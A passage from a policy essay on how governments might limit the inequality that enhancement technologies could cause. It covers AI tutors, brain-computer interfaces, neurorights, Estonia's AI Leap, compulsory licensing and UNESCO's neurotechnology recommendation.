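Buchanan and colleagues doubt that a ban would work. Voluntary restraint would probably collapse, because each company or country gains by going ahead while others hold back. When one government bans a line of research, the work tends to move to places with laxer rules, as happened with gene therapy and human embryonic stem cells. A worldwide ban would need regulators that many countries don't have. An innovation's effects on justice are also hard to predict, so a ban might stop one that would have helped the worst-off. Swindells (2014), in *Economic Inequality and Human Enhancement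 Technology*, also thought that a ban would probably be ineffective. She expected a free market to produce the greatest inequality, and preferred a compromise that ensured access for everyone.

Elite sport has tried such a ban for the longest. Testers take blood and urine from athletes, often without warning, and laboratories typically find a banned substance in 1% to 2% of samples. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 athletes at two competitions in 2011, using a method that hid each person's answer from the researchers. They estimated that about 44% of athletes at one of them, the athletics World Championships, had doped in the previous year. Sport should also be easier to police than ordinary life, because athletes register with a governing body and agree to testing, which few office workers would accept.

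Richer people would find it easier to evade a ban. Suppose a drug raises earnings by 20% and costs 1,000 a year legally or 10,000 on the black market. Someone earning 200,000 would gain 40,000 a year, so the drug would still be worth buying after a ban. Someone earning 40,000 would gain 8,000, so it would be worth buying only while it was legal. Punishment could partly offset this advantage, since a surgeon who risked losing a medical licence would have more to lose than a casual worker.

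A ban on using an enhancement in a particular contest is easier to enforce than a general ban and does less harm. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several Chinese AI companies switched off the feature that answers questions from photographs. Pupils could still use the chatbots for other things, and the restriction needed the cooperation of a few companies instead of millions of candidates. But it did not remove the advantage some candidates had already gained from months with a good AI tutor.

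In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (2026), Keierleber describes New York City parents who demand a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms. One of them, Kelly Clancy, became alarmed when AI-powered reading assessments began to replace physical books in her son's class. The parents' complaint is about the quality of teaching, not inequality, but a classroom ban would affect inequality too, because pupils could still use AI at home, where some families pay for better models and can show their children how to use them.

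### Forbidding it only to the privileged

Giubilini and Minerva (2019) propose in *Enhancing Equality* that people from disadvantaged backgrounds should have access to bioenhancements, and that the law should ban people from privileged backgrounds from using them. Bioenhancements change the body or brain, so the proposal covers drugs and implants but not chatbots.

Giubilini and Minerva argue that people who worry about inequality should support unequal access to enhancement in favour of the disadvantaged instead of rejecting enhancement. They start from the idea that people's opportunities depend largely on social, biological and genetic factors for which they aren't responsible. Debates about equal opportunity have concentrated on the social factors, but bioenhancement would let a society act on the others as well. In a 2015 talk, they compared this proposal with three existing positions.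 Some egalitarians oppose enhancement altogether, but that would leave today's inequalities in place. A second group would favour treatment over enhancement, but treatment offers little to a healthy person from a poor family. Others would give everyone enough enhancement to reach a decent level, but this would allow gaps of any size above that level.

The proposal looks best for positional goods. In the earlier contest for one job, a candidate who was 15 points behind won 24% of the time. Free access for everyone would leave that chance unchanged, because an enhancement worth 10 points would raise both candidates equally. If only the weaker candidate got the enhancement, the chance would rise to 41%.

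The proposal is also easier to defend as compensation for a wrong. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* gives the example of a racist government that kept minority children out of good schools, leaving them less able to compete for jobs as adults. A later government offers them intensive education, which most people would accept as a partial remedy. If education alone were not enough, the government could add a drug that improved learning. It would be odd for others to object that they should get the drug too, since they had already received good schooling.

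If an enhancement isn't a positional good, keeping it from the privileged may help nobody. In the last section's example, shared access gave the richer person 118 and the poorer person 75. Suppose the government instead forbids the richer person to buy the enhancement and taxes them 5 to pay for the poorer person's version. The richer person then has 95 and the poorer person still has 75. The gap falls from 43 to 20 only because the richer person loses 23, so the levelling-down objection applies.

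The rule could also be unfair to the people it excludes. Children don't choose how rich their parents are, and the argument began from factors for which nobody is responsible. A rich family's child with a poor memory could not have a memory drug, while a poor family's child with an excellent memory could. Any income limit would also be arbitrary at the margin. With a limit of 50,000, a child whose parents earned 49,000 could get 10 extra points, but a child whose parents earned 51,000 could not. Because an implant might last for decades, someone could qualify as a poor child and keep the advantage as a rich adult.

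A ban on enhancement only for the rich would be harder to enforce than a general ban. Officials would have to check people's wealth as well as their brains, and some people who legally received a free drug would sell it to those who weren't allowed it. Implants would be harder to pass on, but rich people could travel abroad for them.

No government has tried such a scheme, though the philosopher Keisha Ray has proposed the subsidy half. She suggested giving healthy poor children stimulants that doctors normally prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, because she doubted that society would ever pay for better schools. Sattler, in *Should we medicate healthy children to fight social inequality?*, objects that the evidence for these drugs is weak and that no clinical trial has tested them as enhancers in healthy children. He also expects richer parents to respond by buying pills,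 private schooling or extra lessons for their own children. Giubilini and Minerva's proposed ban would cover the pills, but richer parents could still pay for private schools.

Sattler worries most that poor children would take the medical risk for a problem they didn't cause. Those who still did badly might seem hopeless, and politicians could feel less pressure to improve schools. On this view, giving the disadvantaged exclusive access to the newest enhancement makes them its test subjects. The objection would weaken if adults had already used the enhancement safely for years, but by then it might no longer be the newest.

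*Can Neuromodulation also Enhance Social Inequality?* suggests that the state should leave electrical brain stimulation alone and correct its effects. The state could fund research on enhancers that help people equally. Where rivals had already used every available enhancer, it could adjust the final ranking to handicap people whose bodies respond best, as some races make the strongest horses carry extra weight. Handicaps need reliable measurements of how much each person gained, which researchers can rarely provide even for groups. Handicaps would also be a bad way to choose a surgeon, because patients want the person who will operate best.

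A lottery would restrict the rich less than a ban would, and it wouldn't require anyone to measure privilege. In 1998 Maxwell Mehlman and the physician Jeffrey Botkin proposed a lottery for access to genetic technology. It would suit treatments that are too scarce for everyone to have, and the winners would get the best version. Wealth would no longer decide who was enhanced, but the gap between winners and losers would be as large as before.

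### Licences on condition of sharing

Governments can let companies sell enhancements to the rich but make the companies' exclusive rights conditional on wider access. Buchanan and colleagues give the most detailed version of this proposal. They propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, an international body created by treaty that could authorise compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers make a patented product without the patent owner's permission.

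They developed the proposal mainly for medicines, but they share Wolbring's worry that people without enhancements could become "the newly disabled". They compare shutting these people out of new ways of working to building a courthouse without a ramp, and think both violate people's rights.

The Institute would start by putting a slowly spreading product on a watchlist and warning its maker in private. If nothing improved, it would issue a public warning and then begin authorising a licence. It would have to publish its plan and take comments for perhaps 45 or 60 days before an Assembly voted. The company could still avoid the licence at this stage by making the product more widely available. A licence would apply only in named countries and for one to ten years, and each government would decide whether to use it.

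The Assembly might have 32 members, eight each from industrialised countries, developing countries, charities and similar organisations, and companies that hold patents. Quick action would require a large majority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. If the large majority meant two-thirds, or 22 votes, no single group would have a veto. The developing countries and charities could supply 16 votes and would need six more, including at least five from either the industrialised countries or the companies.

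The Institute would compensate the patent holder directly, so that royalties didn't push up the price. Buchanan and colleagues reject both paying nothing, which would discourage research for poor countries, and paying the full monopoly value, which would reward high prices. Suppose a company sells 10,000 headsets a year in one country for 1,000 each, and each costs 100 to make. Its profit there is 9 million a year. If rivals were licensed to make the headset, they might bring the price down to about 100 and sell 500,000 a year. Compensation of 4 million a year would then cost the Institute 8 per headset, and the company would keep its full profits in other countries.

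Nobody has created the Institute, and Buchanan and colleagues admit that it would be a "hard sell" for drug companies. Individual governments have used compulsory licences, however, with mixed results. In 2012 India let the manufacturer Natco copy Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar for a small royalty, and the price of a month's treatment fell from about 280,000 rupees to 8,800. When Thailand licensed several drugs in 2006 and 2007, the American company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell new medicines there. Buchanan and colleagues would treat such retaliation as an offence, with a fast-track procedure and steeply rising penalties for repeat offenders.

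The Institute would deliver the same product that rich people buy, but only after a delay. That may be acceptable for a drug that stays useful for decades, but several newer versions of an AI model might appear before the Assembly's annual vote. To copy a frontier model, a rival would also need its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Companies usually keep these secret, which is a bigger obstacle than patents. Buchanan and colleagues allow extra payment to a patent holder whose cooperation is essential, but even if a poor country obtained the weights this way, it would still need data centres to run them. A licence would also do little to make brain implants affordable if the surgeon's fee were the main cost.

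Governments could avoid some of these problems by setting conditions before an invention exists. In *The Evolving Brain-Machine Interface*, the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, recommends that publicly funded therapeutic devices follow open standards, with public-interest licences for low-cost versions. A company that disliked the terms could refuse the money. Governments could also set conditions for users. Some already pay for medical training if the new doctors agree to work where doctors are scarce, and a state could pay for a surgeon's enhancement on similar terms.

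### A share of computing power, or a right to AI

Public provision of AI could mean giving people computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated this idea in May 2024 as "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing power used to run a future model, and could use it, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research.

The idea appeals because people would own part of what makes AI valuable instead of depending on a company's free plan. As a rough calculation, suppose the world had 20 million advanced AI chips and eight billion people shared them equally. Each chip would serve 400 people, so each person would have it for 216 seconds a day. If a chip produced 1,000 words a second across all its users, each person would get 216,000 words a day. That is more than almost anyone would read, so the share would be generous for conversation. But an agent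 that reads and rewrites large programs overnight can use far more, so the share would be small for the kind of work that now gives heavy users their lead.

If people could sell their shares, many poor people probably would, and most of the computing would end up with companies again. The scheme would then work as a basic income whose value rose and fell with the price of computing. If they couldn't sell, people with little use for AI would gain little. Either way, someone would have to give up computing that now earns money, and Altman's suggestion didn't settle who.

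The closest thing to a trial so far has been a pair of commercial offers. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap paid plan, and Google offered customers of the phone network Jio 18 months of a paid Gemini plan. Such offers reach many people quickly, but they end when the company chooses and may leave users relying on a tool they can't afford.

Crowcroft and colleagues want the law to recognise access to AI as an "intergenerational civil right". They point out that companies train models on texts, images and research that the public produced over centuries, and compare AI to public libraries, which lend books to everyone whatever their income. Patents and copyrights also expire, so the law already treats knowledge as eventually public. If only some people can afford good models, they can "borrow" abilities that others spent years acquiring.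 Crowcroft and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act regulates risky uses but gives nobody a right to use AI. They call the right intergenerational because it would also limit energy use, so that access today doesn't harm people born later.

Using public knowledge to build an AI model does not by itself oblige a company to offer the model for free. Textbooks also draw on public knowledge, and publishers can still charge for them because writing and printing them costs money. Running a model costs money for every answer. The expiry of patents suggests a narrower rule, under which a company would have to release each model to the public after, say, two years. That would give everyone an older model without making companies pay to run it, but nobody could recall a released model if it turned out to be dangerous.

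Crowcroft and colleagues also sketch "AI Delivery Networks", which would answer requests on many smaller machines near users instead of in a few giant data centres. That could make access cheaper and save energy. But small machines can't run the largest models, so a right that relied on them might guarantee only a basic version unless the network passed difficult requests to bigger computers.

### Assistants for pupils and residents

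Estonia has gone further than most countries in providing AI publicly. Its AI Leap programme started in 2025 in all 154 upper secondary schools at once, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants. The pilot year covered about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers. The education ministry and private partners split the €4 million cost equally. That is about €160 for each pupil and teacher, including training and research. Covering the whole country helps smaller places, which often have to work things out for themselves while big cities are well ahead on technology, according to Euronews (2026).

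Teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025. Pupils had to wait until late January 2026 for a different app, partly because parliament first had to change the law. It uses ChatGPT's technology but asks pupils questions and prompts them to explain their reasoning, rather than writing essays for them. It answers mostly in Estonian, and nobody may use the conversations to train the underlying model. By March, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts. About 7,700 pupils had done so, and just under half of them, fewer than one in five pupils in the pilot, used the app each week.

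Pupils got a less powerful version than paying subscribers. It may be better for learning, since Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam, while those who used one that gave hints did not. But the programme sets a minimum level of access and no maximum, so a richer pupil can use the school app to learn and a paid model to finish coursework.

Equal access to accounts did not lead to equal use. *Tehisaru* (2026), in the Estonian teachers' newspaper *Õpetajate Leht*, reports on interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools. The gap between schools surprised its writer most. In some, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are a small sample, but a national average would not show this kind of problem.

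There is little evidence on results. OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, published in November 2026, introduces a report on the company's work with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), gives the report's figures for Estonia. Of 828 teachers who answered a survey, 794 used AI for work, and 723 estimated that it saved them 1.8 hours a week on average. The pupils' app did worse, scoring 3.07 out of 5 among 182 respondents. Enthusiastic teachers and annoyed pupils may both have been more likely to answer.

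The report doesn't measure learning, and OpenAI warns that accounts, usage and satisfaction don't show that pupils learned more. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and the results are due by the end of 2026. OpenAI's involvement in the trial is awkward because OpenAI advises governments in its report to insist on independent evaluations that a supplier can't block.

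A state that provides an outside company's AI also becomes dependent on that company. A risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists the risks that a price rise could burden the state budget and that a foreign company's app could convey values at odds with Estonia's. Building the app in Estonia would reduce that dependence, but the centre warns that it might be worse and less secure. AI Leap is nonetheless expanding across general and vocational schools, according to a November 2026 report from Eurydice, the EU's network on education systems.

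Bulk buying can make AI tools cheap to provide. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, for some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is less than $2 a month per person, compared with $20 for an individual Plus subscription. Kazakhstan arranged the same product for about 165,000 educators. In its 2026 budget, Singapore promised six months of premium AI tools to citizens who take approved AI courses. Linking access to training matters because many people gain little from a tool they don't know how to use. However, people with time for a course will benefit most, and six months may be too short to keep up with new models.

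### Who pays for brain implants

Public bodies pay for medical implants but generally not for headsets or AI subscriptions, so their rules on fees and insurance largely decide who gets an implant. In March 2025 China's National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees public health insurance, created separate billing items for implanting a brain-computer interface (BCI), removing one and fitting a non-invasive one. Hubei province then set the first prices, at 6,552 yuan (about $900) for implantation, 3,139 yuan for removal and 966 yuan for each non-invasive fitting.

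An official fee lets hospitals charge for the procedure and stops them from charging whatever a desperate patient will pay. But it covers only the medical work, not the implant, which is likely to cost much more. Insurers decide separately which items to reimburse, so a patient without reimbursement may still have to pay most of the cost. A fee set too low could also discourage hospitals from offering the operation.

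European companies face a different obstacle, because each country decides what its health system will pay for. The Centre for Future Generations' *Wired for the future* proposes that a group of EU countries pool their reimbursement, so that companies can grow and patients across the group get access. A second white paper, *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*, adds joint procurement among willing states. This would be supported by a Neurotechnology Funding Board, which both papers recommend.

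Pooling matters most for rare conditions. Suppose ten countries each have 100 suitable patients, and it costs a company 2 million to win approval for payment in each. The cost is 20,000 per patient if every country runs its own process, and 2,000 if all ten share one. Without pooling, the company would probably apply only in the richest countries. Belgium and the Netherlands did something similar in 2018, when they jointly negotiated the price of Spinraza, a drug for a rare muscle-wasting disease.

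Members with very different budgets find it harder to agree on a shared price. If Germany and Bulgaria paid the same, Bulgaria might drop out, and the scheme would then exclude some of the patients who most needed it. The Digital Cooperation Organization recommends tiered pricing, under which poorer health systems pay less for therapeutic BCIs. Tiered pricing works better for implants than for pills, because nobody can resell a cheap implant in another country once it is in a patient.

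Reimbursement alone doesn't ensure that patients get implants. Spinal cord stimulators, which use electrical pulses to relieve chronic pain, are an established treatment, yet the Centre for Future Generations reports that only about 5% of suitable patients get them or similar therapies. It blames a shortage of specialists and low awareness as well as a lack of funding. A country that paid for BCIs but had only two hospitals able to implant them would mainly help people who lived nearby.

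Insurance is one of the few policies that can give people the best version of an implant, because insured patients usually receive the same one as anyone else. But health insurance pays for treatment rather than enhancement. One scientist interviewed for *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* expected enhancement to be very costly and "probably not coverable by insurance". If implants ever improve healthy people's abilities, the public systems that share out medical implants fairly won't cover that use, and healthy people will have to buy them privately, unless governments extend insurance to enhancement.

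### Open hardware and shared brain data

The Open Knowledge Foundation wants to change who controls the technology so that fewer people depend on one company's prices. It proposes a "BrainCommons" of shared neural infrastructure. Affected communities could own data trusts, which would hold their brain recordings and decide who may use them. The foundation also suggests testing patent pools, in which several patent holders offer their inventions under a single licence.

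Two of its other demands would help people who already own a device. Users could move their trained neural profile, the record of how their brain signals match their intentions, to another maker's hardware. They would also have a right to know how the device works, so that they could repair it or connect it to other devices. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020 and left more than 350 blind people with ageing devices in their eyes that nobody would upgrade or reliably repair.

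Open designs already exist for simple equipment. OpenBCI, a company in New York, has sold EEG boards with published designs for about a decade, and hobbyists and universities use them. A shared store of recordings from many kinds of people could also help software interpret brain signals from people missing from companies' own data. For now, the best implants are harder to share than basic headsets, because a manufacturer still has to prove each implant safe and a hospital has to put it in.

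The foundation's own demand for accountability may make this harder. It wants manufacturers of every BCI to be liable for harm regardless of intent, and thinks standard open-source licences, which often disclaim responsibility, are not enough. A large company can insure itself against such claims, but a volunteer with a free headset design probably can't, and might not publish it unless the law put the liability on whoever builds and sells the device.

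## Rights and rules on enhancement

A legal right to an enhancement is harder to withdraw than government funding for it, and legal rules can also protect people who don't want to be enhanced. Most proposals for such rights and rules concern neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system, so they don't apply to ordinary chatbots.

### How fair access became a neuroright

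Neurorights are proposed human rights that protect the brain and mind. One influential list grew out of a three-day workshop in 2017, which Goering, Klein and colleagues (2021) describe in *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies*. The participants, including the Columbia University neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, discussed identity and agency, privacy, bias, and enhancement. In a short paper in *Nature* after the workshop, Yuste and colleagues wrote that they expected that pressure to adopt enhancing devices would change social norms, raise problems of unequal access and create new kinds of discrimination.

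In the 2017 paper, Yuste and colleagues proposed national and international guidelines to limit which enhancing devices people could use and in what circumstances, but they did not propose a right to enhancement. They doubted that outright bans would work, because a ban could drive a technology underground. Within a few years, the NeuroRights Initiative, which Yuste founded at Columbia, drew up a list of five rights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, protection from bias and fair access to mental augmentation.

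A right to equal access requires only that everyone be treated alike, so a government could respect it by banning a device for everyone. A right to adequate access would require the government to ensure that people could get the device. The initiative's list includes equal access but doesn't specify how much access people should have.

Other lists leave out fair access. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, also writing in 2017, proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. According to *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* (Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini, 2023), Ienca regards fair access as a precondition of cognitive liberty, because people who can't get an enhancement aren't free to choose it. But a liberty doesn't usually oblige the state to provide the means of exercising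 it, just as freedom of the press doesn't oblige the state to buy people printing presses.

Robertson, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, reviewed 51 sets of ethical guidelines published by mid-2023. Justice was the most common theme, appearing in 25. Only seven discussed neurorights, mostly as protection for brain data or against manipulation. Seven raised concerns specifically about fair access to enhancement, and five aimed to discourage research on enhancement. Nearly half of the guidelines came from the United States, and China was the only Global South country represented. None reported involving people with lived experience of the technology or members of marginalised communities, although a right to fair access is meant to help people who are usually left out.

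### What Chile did with the idea

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Yuste presented his ideas at conferences organised by a Senate committee and took part in the discussions of the reform. In October 2021, Law 21.383 added a passage to the constitution's article on physical and psychological integrity that requires science and technology to serve people, and the law to "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

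The passage on brain activity in Chile's constitution doesn't mention enhancement or fair access. In the first major court case on it, in August 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete the brain data that its headset had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the reform.

Chilean legislators drafted a separate law on neurotechnology, which the Chamber of Deputies was still discussing in mid-2023. Yuste's list influenced the draft, but Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini found no article that created a right to fair access to enhancement. They also found that the draft's definition of neurotechnology, which covers "devices, methods or instruments" that connect with the nervous system, left unclear whether drugs counted.

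Drugs matter here because they are the cheapest and most widely used enhancers. If the definition included them, a court might conclude that healthy people had a right to stimulants such as methylphenidate, which Chilean health law doesn't let them obtain for enhancement. If it excluded them, the law would cover expensive devices that few people use but not the pills that students already take. British advisers who proposed rules for neurotechnology avoided this uncertainty by explicitly excluding drugs.

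### Wishes, social pressure and cost

Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini describe enhancement as closer to a wish than to a basic need. They worry that a state that paid for it might neglect treatment, and they cite a comparison of brain enhancement with Botox. The objection is convincing for a healthy adult who would like to concentrate better, but weaker once other people start to require the enhancement. An email address, for example, was a convenience in 1995, but twenty years later many employers accepted job applications only online. A right to an enhancement could apply only once schools, employers or public offices began to expect it.

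A right to enhancement could also create pressure to use it. The legal scholars Diego and Luisa Borbón argued that a right to fair access would conflict with the neuroright to free will, because it would help create new social norms that led people to accept enhancement. Some rights do come with obligations, as in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to education and makes elementary education compulsory. But pressure doesn't depend on a legal right. Most Americans in the Pew survey expected people to feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread, and the survey hadn't mentioned a right to one. A right would add to the pressure mainly by increasing the number of users, and a right to refuse could offset some of that.

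Nobody has worked out what fair access would cost, partly because nobody has defined the term. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini ask whether it means access to information, a subsidy for anyone who wants an enhancement, or enhancements supplied to people with a special need, such as surgeons, pilots and night workers. In a country with 15 million adults, for example, a $500 device for each would cost $7.5 billion. Supplying only 300,000 workers with a special need would cost $150 million, and an information campaign might cost a few million.

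Enhancement might cost more than the price of the device. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini also ask who would pay if an enhancer caused addiction or a lasting disability. The state could cover the damage, or it could require users to insure themselves, which would make enhancement harder to afford for the people the right was meant to help.

Legislators could answer these questions in an ordinary law and revise it as prices and evidence changed. If they put an undefined right in a constitution, judges would have to answer the questions case by case. The physician and ethicist Joseph Fins also criticised Chile's reform in 2022, arguing that it focused on negative rights, which protect people from interference, and that governments should pay more attention to capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do.

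### UNESCO's paragraphs on access and enhancement

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers enhancement as well as medicine, and applies to some data from outside the brain, such as eye movements and heart rate, if software can use them to infer a person's mental state. It therefore covers smart glasses with neural sensors, but usually not an AI tutor on a laptop.

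Paragraphs 29 and 81 concern fair access. A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom summarises them as a duty to prioritise equitable access to "evidence-based and reliable" neurotechnology, whatever a person's wealth or location. Benefits for health and the common good come first. These paragraphs would give a state no reason to subsidise a concentration headband that had never been shown to work. The brochure lists the duty under medical, rehabilitative and assistive uses, so the duty is closer to a promise of treatment than to a right to enhancement.

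Under paragraph 118, healthy children with full cognitive function should not use neurotechnology to optimise their performance. Children may use it for medical reasons and for other scientifically proven purposes that serve their interests, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. If governments enforced this, rich parents could not buy their healthy children a neural advantage, and other parents would feel less pressure to keep up. Like the ban Giubilini and Minerva propose, this would in effect bar one group from enhancement, but the group would be defined by children's health rather than family wealth.

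Wealth could still affect who counts as needing help. The New York Times found in 2019 that high-school students in the richest American school districts were about twice as likely as the national average to have a type of disability plan that can provide extra time in exams. If a diagnosis gave a child access to a useful neural device, parents who could pay for private assessments would have an advantage. Paragraph 118 also leaves parents free to buy a better AI tutor, which for now is much more effective than a headband.

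Paragraph 156 addresses inequality most directly. It commits states to ensuring that their policies and laws on neurotechnology for enhancement don't worsen social inequality, cause discrimination or compromise human dignity. But a state with no policy on enhancement might claim to comply while private sales widened the gap. The paragraph also doesn't specify how to measure inequality. In the earlier example of three policies, shared access was more unequal than a ban when measured by the difference but less unequal when measured by the ratio, so whether it complied with paragraph 156 could depend on the measure used.

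The provisions on refusal are more specific. Under paragraph 124, employers may introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Workers can take part only if they opt in, and they must be able to opt out at any time. Other paragraphs protect children from pressure at school, including from classmates.

### What a non-binding text can do

UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes UNESCO's neurotechnology recommendation as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. Nobody can sue a government for ignoring paragraph 156, and UNESCO can't fine it for doing so. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the recommendation also addresses research organisations and private companies, which are equally free to disregard it.

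Member states have one firm duty under UNESCO's constitution, which is to submit each new recommendation to their competent authorities, usually a ministry or parliament, within a year of the end of the conference that adopted it. For this recommendation, the deadline was November 2026. The authorities can decide to do nothing, but officials who want a law can draw on a text that governments with very different views have already accepted. According to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, UNESCO has also offered to help states review their policies and draw up plans, as it does for its earlier recommendation on AI.

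As part of the follow-up, the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) and its Canadian and German counterparts published an explanatory brochure in March. The brochure turns selected paragraphs of the Recommendation into examples of national policy. British officials had already helped to draft the Recommendation (Smedley, 2025).

It is harder to show that the Recommendation has changed a national law on enhancement. Laws that resemble parts of it often have other origins, as Colorado and California began to protect neural data in 2024, a year before the Recommendation, and Chile's reform came earlier still. These laws also concern privacy more than access. The United States, where Neuralink is based, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, so the Recommendation will have less influence in the country whose companies may matter most.

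### The right to refuse and the gap in discrimination law

In a November 2026 report summarised by Nexithon Technologies, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations made nine recommendations on augmentative brain-computer interfaces. They want governments to regulate each use of a device rather than the device itself, protect the right to refuse, deal with equity early and protect neural data. They also recommend making devices reversible, holding companies accountable for a device's whole life, coordinating regulators, monitoring the technology and its market, and considering what the public will accept.

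A regulator judging a use of enhancement technology would ask which ability it affects, who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people can really refuse. For example, some mining and aviation companies are trying out brain-reading devices that detect fatigue. These devices affect alertness, and both the company and the workers gain if there are fewer accidents. The workers bear most of the risk, since they could lose shifts over a bad reading. Whether they can really refuse depends on what happens to those who do.

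The report identifies schools, workplaces and the armed forces as places where people find it hard to refuse because they depend on someone with power over them. An employer can call a headband optional and still promote the people who wear it. Medical-device law covers safety and data-protection law covers consent, but neither prevents this kind of pressure.

From January 2027, California will ban employers from using AI-enabled workplace tools to collect workers' neural data, with exceptions for safety and for some defence and aerospace work. These exceptions cover some of the jobs where employers have the strongest reasons to monitor staff. The ban does not protect workers who lose promotions to colleagues who bought enhancements privately.

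Anti-discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, sex and disability, but it doesn't yet distinguish between augmented and non-augmented people who work or study together. The report recommends making that distinction before differences in access to enhancement produce a two-tier workforce.

American discrimination law offers more protection when access to enhancement differs by race than when it differs by wealth. Suppose a job requires applicants to use an EEG headset, and 60% of white applicants but only 30% of Black applicants can use it because its electrodes work poorly through tightly curled hair. The Black applicants' pass rate is half that of the white applicants. American regulators have traditionally treated a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign of discrimination, so a rejected Black applicant might have a case. If the headset worked equally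 well for everyone, but 60% of rich applicants and 30% of poor ones could afford it, the disparity would be the same size. A poor applicant would usually have no case, though, because American law doesn't treat poverty as a protected characteristic.

Legislators could make it illegal to require an enhancement or ask about one. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is a precedent, since it bars employers from using genetic information in hiring and promotion. But an employer could still choose the applicant with the best results, who might be the enhanced one. If the law forbade that too, a hospital couldn't prefer a surgeon with steadier hands if an implant had steadied them. A law against requiring enhancement is therefore much easier to justify than a law against rewarding its results, although the second would do more to reduce inequality.

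Nexithon Technologies objects that the report names no employer, school or military unit using these devices to enhance people, and that monitoring is the more urgent problem. That is true of neural devices in 2026, but an early rule on equity would be easier to pass because no group of enhanced people yet has an advantage to defend.

Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, want EU law to distinguish therapeutic uses from enhancing ones. This would be simpler to apply than RAND Europe's continuum from treatment to augmentation, but more would depend on the classification of borderline cases, such as a stroke patient who recovers and keeps using the device at work.

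### Who controls the infrastructure

Rules on devices and data may not cover the companies that run the systems behind them. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, made this argument in a September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. The group defines neuro-AI infrastructure as the devices, data pipelines, AI models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that collect brain data and use it to build and run products. It compares the infrastructure's potential to that of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

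The group argues that protecting each person's data isn't enough, because neuro-AI systems may infer mental states that people haven't expressed, adapt to their reactions and influence their thinking through continuous feedback. The infrastructure also reflects political and economic choices, so the group wants policy to cover many areas of regulation together. It acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed, and wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

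The right to delete personal data can restore some privacy, but it gives individual users little control over a company's model. If one of a million users deletes their recordings, the model will work almost exactly as before. The company still decides what the model does, whom it works well for and what it costs, all of which affect inequality. A company with more users also collects more recordings, which can improve its decoding software and attract still more users. Rivals then find it harder to offer a cheaper product, and a government that buys devices for poorer people may have only one supplier to bargain with.

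Open standards and shared data, which the Open Knowledge Foundation proposes, would weaken this advantage. Competition law could help too, if regulators acted before one company had most of the data. Neither approach would guarantee that everyone could afford the product.

### An access floor and a refusal floor

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) covers both access and refusal in one set of rules. A cognitive digital twin is an AI model of a particular person's thinking that predicts what the person would do or acts on their behalf. In one hypothetical case, a designer named Maya has a twin that answers her emails and attends minor meetings. Colleagues like the quick replies, but the twin commits her to deadlines that she would have questioned.

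Twins could widen inequality if only rich people and powerful institutions had them. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore propose an access floor, the minimum access to twins that people need to take part in work, education or health care. Examples include a memory aid for someone with dementia and a system that speaks for someone who can't. They also propose a refusal floor, so that people can decline to use a twin without losing access to work, education, care or public services.

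People who can't afford an enhancement and people who don't want one need different protections, and a policy can provide one without the other. For example, a city might expect people to apply for housing benefit through an AI assistant. Of 1,000 applicants, 700 already have one, 200 want one but can't afford it, and 100 don't want one. If the city gives free assistants to the 200 but closes its in-person counter, the 100 have to use an assistant or lose their benefit. If it keeps the counter open but gives out no assistants, the 100 can still apply, but the 200 miss anything else an assistant would have found for them, such as a second benefit worth $400 a year. The city might also record all 300 people at the counter as having opted out, although 200 of them wanted an assistant and couldn't afford one.

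Guaranteeing access to a tool without also protecting the right to refuse it can make refusal harder. As more people use the tool, it becomes cheaper for an office to drop the alternative, and non-users find it harder to compete, as in the earlier example of a rising hiring standard. Denmark gives limited protection to refusal in ordinary digital services. Residents normally receive official letters online, but people who can't manage this, for example because of a disability or because they have no computer, can apply for paper. Full protection would also cover people who could use the online system but would rather not.

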